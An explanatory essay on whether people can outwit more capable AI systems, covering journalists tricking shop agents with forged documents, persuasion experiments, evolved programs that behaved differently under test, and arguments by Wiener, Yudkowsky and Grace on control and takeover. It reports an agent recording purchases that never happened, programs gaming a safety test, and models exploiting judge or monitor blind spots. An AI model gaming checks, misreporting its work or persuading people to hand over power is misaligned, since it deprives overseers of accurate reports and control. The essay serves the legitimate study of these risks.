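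Andon Labs has since moved on to cafés and shops. In April, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described a boutique run by an agent called Luna, which handled hiring, stock and prices while human staff greeted customers and filled the shelves. In June, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described how about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break another of the firm's agents, which was buying supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues, but it couldn't keep up with dozens of requests at once. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

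The rejected letter is a good sign, but one forgery is a much easier test than three weeks of pressure from a newsroom. Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, also claims that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". But he sells the product and hasn't backed the claim with results from an independent test like the *Journal*'s.

### Agents that bargain with each other

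The shop tests had no control group, so they can't show how much the better model helped. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a better-controlled comparison, although nobody in it was trying to trick the agents. In December 2025, 69 employees each had a Claude agent with $100 to spend buy and sell belongings for them. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

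For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on average. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Yet people rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect.

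By the definitions used here, Opus outplayed Haiku rather than outwitting it, because it didn't depend on one repeatable flaw. Other studies have found biases that an opponent could use deliberately. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested buying and selling agents in a simulated market. Every model tested tended to accept the first offer it received, and replying quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as making a better offer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal. The opening offers largely decided the outcome, which suggests that an opponent could gain by starting with an extreme one.

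Changing the instructions can reduce some of these biases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports tests from September 2025 in which an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied a shopping agent's odds of choosing a product by about nine. When the agent was told to put price first and ignore where a product appeared on the page, the badge multiplied the odds by only 1.3. But the agent also gave much less weight to customers' ratings under these instructions, so a seller of cheap, bad products might have found it easier to exploit.

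### Which of these weaknesses come from fixed rules?

The chess program Rybka comes closest to the popular picture of a machine that people beat because it can't depart from its programming. Its formula for evaluating positions overvalued rooks in blocked positions, and it made the same mistake in game after game. But limited search was also part of the problem, and more computing power would have let Rybka search further ahead without any change to its rules.

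The Marines beat the detector by putting it in a situation its training had not covered. A system that kept learning during the test would still have missed the first box, because it could not correct the mistake until someone or something had pointed it out.

AI agents struggle with long tasks for a different reason. Their memory and attention are limited, so an agent that handles weeks of messages, or dozens of orders at once, can lose track of what it was supposed to do. Keeping a separate list of orders may help more than using a more capable model.

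The journalists' forged minutes worked because the shop agents trusted what people told them, which Anthropic suspects comes from training models to be helpful. Rigid rules would have prevented this, since nobody can talk an ordinary vending machine into giving away its stock. But an ordinary vending machine also can't find a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk when a customer asks for some. The journalists exploited the same willingness to act on people's messages that made the agents useful. People fall for forged documents too, but a shop assistant who had given away a PlayStation would probably be more careful the next time. Claudius went back to offering discount codes within days, so a customer whose trick had worked once had good reason to try it again.

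## Who has the advantage when people and a more capable AI try to outwit each other?

Many people take comfort in the hope that, however capable an AI system becomes, somebody inventive will find a way to stop it if it ever works against us. They reason that the system still runs a program, that every program has gaps, and that people can find and use those gaps because they don't run on a program themselves.

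Any system that has to cope with an open-ended world probably has blind spots, and KataGo's survived three attempts at repair. But a blind spot helps people only if they find it before the damage is done. Machines could also outwit people. If a system is more capable than its human opponents, meaning that it is better at most of the work the contest involves, including planning, then it matters a good deal whether people have blind spots too.

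### Machines that guessed what people would do

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, to play matching pennies against their colleagues. The machine tried to match the person's choice. Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), gave a practical reason for the project. A computer that could adjust itself might be valuable to telephone companies, which serve many people whose needs keep changing.

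A person could break even by tossing a coin, but people who choose in their heads fall into patterns, such as switching sides after two losses. According to Bailey, who wrote an online version of Shannon's machine, Shannon thought people were a poor source of random behaviour.

Shannon's machine looked for patterns in eight situations. According to his 1953 memo, which Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes, the situation depended on three things: whether the person had won or lost the round before last, whether they had then repeated or changed their choice, and whether they had won or lost the last round. For each situation, the machine stored what the person had done next on the last two occasions. If they had done the same thing both times, it predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

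Suppose you lose with left, switch to right and lose again. The last two times this happened, you switched again. The machine therefore predicts that you will go back to left, and it picks left too.

Shannon's machine had only 16 bits of memory, two for each of eight situations, but it "beat all comers", according to a book review in the South China Morning Post. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) mentions one exception, Shannon himself.

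The machine's rule does have a gap, and anyone who knows the rule can work out how to use it. When the machine has seen you do the same thing twice in some situation, do the opposite, and you are certain to win. Its two memories for that situation now differ, so next time it guesses at random and you win half the time. Use that round to repeat your last action, so that the memories match again and you know what the machine will predict. You then alternate between certain wins and even chances, which gives an average of

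$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

of the rounds. The difficulty is that you have to keep all 16 bits in your head and update them as you play. So a very simple fixed program beat people who played naturally, would have drawn with people who used a coin, and would have lost badly to anyone who could run its program faster than the game moved.

Hagelbarger's machine was larger and played more cautiously. For each situation, it kept a running count, between −3 and +3, of whether repeating or changing its last choice would have won. If it had won its last two plays in that situation, it always followed the count. If it had won one of them, it followed the count three-quarters of the time, and if it had lost both, it chose at random. When the engineers connected the two machines for thousands of rounds, Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45.

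Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, simulated both machines. Shannon's won all ten of their 100-round games, by 55.8 to 44.2 on average. Hagelbarger's was ahead in three of the ten after 50 rounds, because neither machine had much of a record to work from yet. A program that looked for longer repeated patterns beat both machines. It usually beat people too, but Breazu and colleagues didn't run enough of those games for a firm conclusion.

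Studying an opponent's habits is an old method. Wiener pointed out that Nelson could risk being bold at sea because he knew how little experience the continental navies had, and that Napoleon exploited the rigidity of the Austrian general Wurmser. Neither commander assumed that his enemy would find the best reply. Wiener thought that a chess player could likewise play against the opponent's record instead of assuming a perfect opponent. A machine can do this with people if it has enough records of what they do, and today's language models train on an enormous number of such records.

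### Persuading people

People don't put much effort into a trivial decision like picking left or right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied a more serious one, whether to support a policy for the UK, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first reported in June 2026. Volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, usually of about 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them to support it. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something that wasn't political.

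| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | How much further AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

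Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After eight hours of coaching, they shifted opinions by about one point more than before, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Much like the KataGo attackers, these debaters had a copy of their opponent to practise on. It helped them much less, perhaps because the contest gave them no way to attack the AI and they could only try to argue better than it did in front of somebody else.

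Coached debaters did exactly as well as the AI when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Without those limits, people did worse than the AI, which wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. So in this kind of conversation, the AI's advantage came mostly from writing more, and faster. A website or a regulator could impose such limits, but an opponent in a real contest would have no reason to accept them.

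Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving volunteers a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, although the canvassers' firm had collected money for the charity for seven years.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the AI systems outwitted people or just made better arguments. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed. When more of the claims were false, volunteers were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so a persuader who makes that many can exploit a real weakness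 in how people decide. However, the figures compare averages for groups of conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether people took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case or just came across one argument they liked.

The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Nor could they detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The volunteers were paid, had agreed to take part, and were talking to strangers by text, so a trusted friend or a good speaker in the same room might do better against an AI than these experts did. The results are therefore poor evidence that AI could permanently change what a population thinks. But a brief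 effect may be enough to outwit someone who has to decide this afternoon whether to approve an AI system's request.

### Pictures that mislead both

People can alter a picture of an elephant so slightly that it looks the same to us, yet a neural network confidently classifies it as a clock. This is among the best-known weaknesses of learned systems, and for a long time people seemed not to share it. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that we do, to a small degree. They altered one copy of a picture so that networks would classify it as a cat and another so that networks would classify it as something else, then asked people which copy looked more like a cat. Neither looked much like one, but people chose the "cat" copy more often than chance, even when no point in the picture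 had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The effect on people is small. Nobody in the experiment mistook an elephant for a clock, and people resist this kind of trick far better than the networks do. But alterations that the researchers designed using only networks still influenced people. An attacker may therefore not need a copy of a human mind to search for things that sway it, because a network that has learned from similar material may be a good enough substitute.

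### Programs that met the letter of a rule

Designers try to control a system through the rules and tests they set for it, but a search can find gaps in these just as people find gaps in a program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many others, collects examples. In one, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry evolved to play extremely far away from the other pieces. Its opponents crashed when they ran out of memory trying to expand their representation of the board to include the new move, so the entry won by forfeit.

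In another story, the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs got faster anyway, because they had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs typical of the test environment and to copy quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test the same kind of inputs as the main environment. After that, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, at random, so a few got through the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by measuring the programs' speed in the main environment.

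No program in these stories was trying to fool anybody. Selection kept programs that passed the test, and slowing down during the test let them pass. Ofria won in the end because he had time to notice that something was wrong, he could stop everything while he thought, and his programs couldn't do any harm in the meantime. People can't count on all of these advantages with systems that act in the world, and in 2026 AI agents reached real computer systems without authorisation.

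### Understanding that arrives too late

Wiener had worried about time in 1960. People can always criticise a machine in principle, he wrote, but their criticism may have no effect "until long after it is relevant". He compared this to driving. By the time our senses have told us that something is in the way and we have braked, the car may already have hit a wall. What matters is whether

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

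where the terms on the left are how long people take to notice a problem, understand it and do something about it, and the term on the right is how long the machine takes to do damage that they can't reverse. An off switch shortens only the third of these. Wiener compared people who have the power to intervene but lack the information to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles work perfectly well, but they don't report their position, so he falls over.

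Things can go wrong even when the machine is no more intelligent than its operators. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and the owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, taken from the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy would have drowned if he had needed to look up the spell that stops the broom.

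Time can also favour people. KataGo wasn't carrying out a plan that the attackers had to stop, so it didn't matter how long their search took. A month-long search would be useless against a system that could finish something harmful in a week.

Wiener also argued that learning can protect a machine from tricks that used to beat it. Later evidence supports a weaker claim, that learning reliably removes only the particular trick. Retraining stopped the original ring attack on KataGo but not slightly different ones, and Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, whose weights stayed fixed, went back to giving discounts within days. To rely on outwitting such a system, people would have to keep finding new tricks at least as fast as the system, or the company behind it, dealt with the old ones.

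Wiener thought people still had an advantage. He ranked decisions in levels: tactics, then strategy, then the considerations behind the strategy, then the question of how much of the past is still a good guide. The machines of 1960 worked on the lowest levels. He expected that "for a long time" the brain would be better at some level, although that level might keep rising. People still make many of the highest-level decisions about AI, including whether to build a system, what it may connect to, and whether to have a contest with it at all. They don't need to outwit an AI to make these decisions, but they do have to make them before the contest starts.

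### What made the known exploits possible

The successes people have had against machines so far had several things in common.

| | Ring attack on KataGo | Blocked positions against Rybka | Somersaults and a cardboard box | Forged documents for the shop agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the target stay the same? | Yes | Yes | Apparently | The weights did, within each version |
| Did people have a copy? | Yes | They didn't need one | No | No |
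| How many attempts? | About a million training games | Many online games | Apparently one per Marine | Weeks of messages |
| What did a failure cost? | A game | A game | A Marine was spotted | The agent refused |

In every case, people could also see at once whether the trick had worked.

The number of attempts makes an enormous difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

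$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a system has a weakness that one idea in 10,000 would exploit. Someone who can try 100,000 ideas will almost certainly find one that works, since the chance of failing every time is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who gets a single try at the same system has a 0.01% chance of success.

In a single contest with a system that adapts, where losing would be a disaster, a trick that worked in earlier tests may fail because the system has changed since then. A failed attempt may also alert the system, as it would a human guard. People might not find out whether a trick had worked, because a system that could plan ahead might do better by letting them think it had. And if the first failure were serious enough, they couldn't learn from it.

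People are best placed when they have access to a copy of the system. A company that trains an AI system can run it as often as it likes, reset it, and look inside it. It can do most of its searching for weaknesses safely beforehand and save what it finds for the contest. Kellin Pelrine's wins with the ring plan, some of them against programs he had no copy of, show that this can work. But the practice is useful only if the copy behaves in tests as the real system will behave outside them. Ofria's programs, which had no intelligence, came to behave differently in tests, and a more capable system might recognise tests in many more ways.

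The Marines are the best evidence for the hope that people can outwit a more capable AI, because they had no copy of the detector to practice on and their tricks apparently worked the first time. But the detector wasn't more capable than the Marines, and it was worse than any of them at noticing a person in a box. Their success is a reason to expect surprises from narrow systems, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that could work out why a box was moving.

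An AI trying to outwit people also has some of these conditions in its favor. No one can copy a person, but people share so many habits that what works on one often works on another. Shannon's machine didn't need a copy of anybody. An AI system that talks to millions of people can make a very large number of attempts with little effort, and most of its failures have no consequences for it. Human nature also changes slowly.

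### Does greater intelligence settle the matter?

The conclusions of the researchers who attacked KataGo partly support the hope. Wang and colleagues concluded that even superhuman systems can fail in surprising ways. Tseng and colleagues added that protecting a program is this hard even in Go, which has exact rules and clear winners, so it will probably be harder in open-ended settings. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, and Euan McLean argued in 2023 that people should plan for the possibility that AI systems stay exploitable however capable they become. This seems sensible, because greater skill didn't remove the weakness to rings, and nothing in how developers train today's systems guarantees that their worst performance will improve along with their average. But the studies cover one game and programs that learned by self-play, and the flaw took a large computer search to find.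 They are much better evidence that flaws will probably exist than that people will find them when they need to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thinks the problem is that people can't imagine everything a more capable AI might do. If you could predict every move of a much better chess player, you would play as well as they do. You can be confident that they will win without knowing how. So a plan that blocks every option you can think of may still leave others open. In one of his examples, someone from the tenth century tries to guess how a person in the twentieth century cools a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but they wouldn't think of an air conditioner. Even if you showed them a design for one, they wouldn't see why it should work, because it relies on a relation between pressure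 and temperature that nobody had discovered yet.

Yudkowsky accepts that this doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where anyone can list all the moves. It applies to rich domains, and the real world is one of the richest. The argument is a convincing objection to anyone who feels safe because they can't think of a way for the system to win, but it doesn't show that the system has no blind spots. KataGo was far better at Go than Pelrine, a strong amateur, yet he beat it with a plan it hadn't taken into account. People can also make the domain less rich, for example by limiting what a system can connect to. That helps as long as the limits hold and nobody persuades the people enforcing them to lift them.

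Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the assumption, which both sides tend to share, that the more intelligent party wins. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what other people have discovered and shared, and from his place in a society that lets him use it. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat more intelligent than any person would still face whole societies with money, legal rights, allies and AI tools of their own.

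She also doubts that there is much room to do better than people at some tasks. No amount of intelligence will win at noughts and crosses against a careful child, and perhaps nobody can predict the weather, or other people, much further ahead than we already do. Intelligence also doesn't obviously bring control in the cases we can observe. Elephants don't control gnats, and an American with an IQ of 130 apparently earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than one with an average IQ.

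These are good reasons to doubt that a slightly superhuman system would quickly take over. They give little reason to think people could outwit one, because on Grace's account people keep their advantage through numbers, resources and trust, even if they never find a blind spot. Some of her comparisons are less reassuring about a direct contest. She expects plenty of room for improvement in competitive tasks, where being better than the opponent is enough, and guesses that AI systems would beat people at absorbing information and coordinating. She also imagines a world in which AI systems have no property or votes but speak so persuasively that people are constantly at risk of handing them power. That was a thought experiment in 2022. Findings by Hackenburg and colleagues have since made such persuasion more realistic, though the shifts in opinion mostly disappear within months and fall far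 short of handing over power.

Grace concluded that the danger was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Her argument and Yudkowsky's are partly compatible. People may have a large advantage while AI systems depend on them for resources and permission, as Grace argues, and still be unable to safely assume that they have accounted for every way of losing it, as Yudkowsky argues.

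### A flaw that anyone can use

Suppose the hope comes true and a very capable AI system keeps a blind spot that lets people outwit it. Anyone could exploit that blind spot, including people who mean harm. A sentence that makes the system abandon a harmful plan would be useful in an emergency, but a similar sentence might make it abandon its safeguards and help somebody design a weapon. The journalists who used forged minutes to get free snacks from a shop agent used a method that would have worked equally well for a thief.

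Keeping the flaw secret would help only for a while. Scriven advises saving such knowledge for an important occasion, but that works only if no one else discovers the flaw, and other people can search for it too, often with the same tools. If the developers hear of it, they have every reason to repair it, because the system is dangerous to sell until they do. After the repair, people can no longer use the trick they were counting on.

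Other AI systems can exploit flaws too. Companies increasingly use one model to judge or monitor another's work. Gleave and McLean pointed out that if the judge has blind spots, training the other model to satisfy the judge amounts to a search for them, much like the search that found the rings. The judge, which was supposed to be on our side, is then the fixed target, and the other model can make many attempts against it with little effort.
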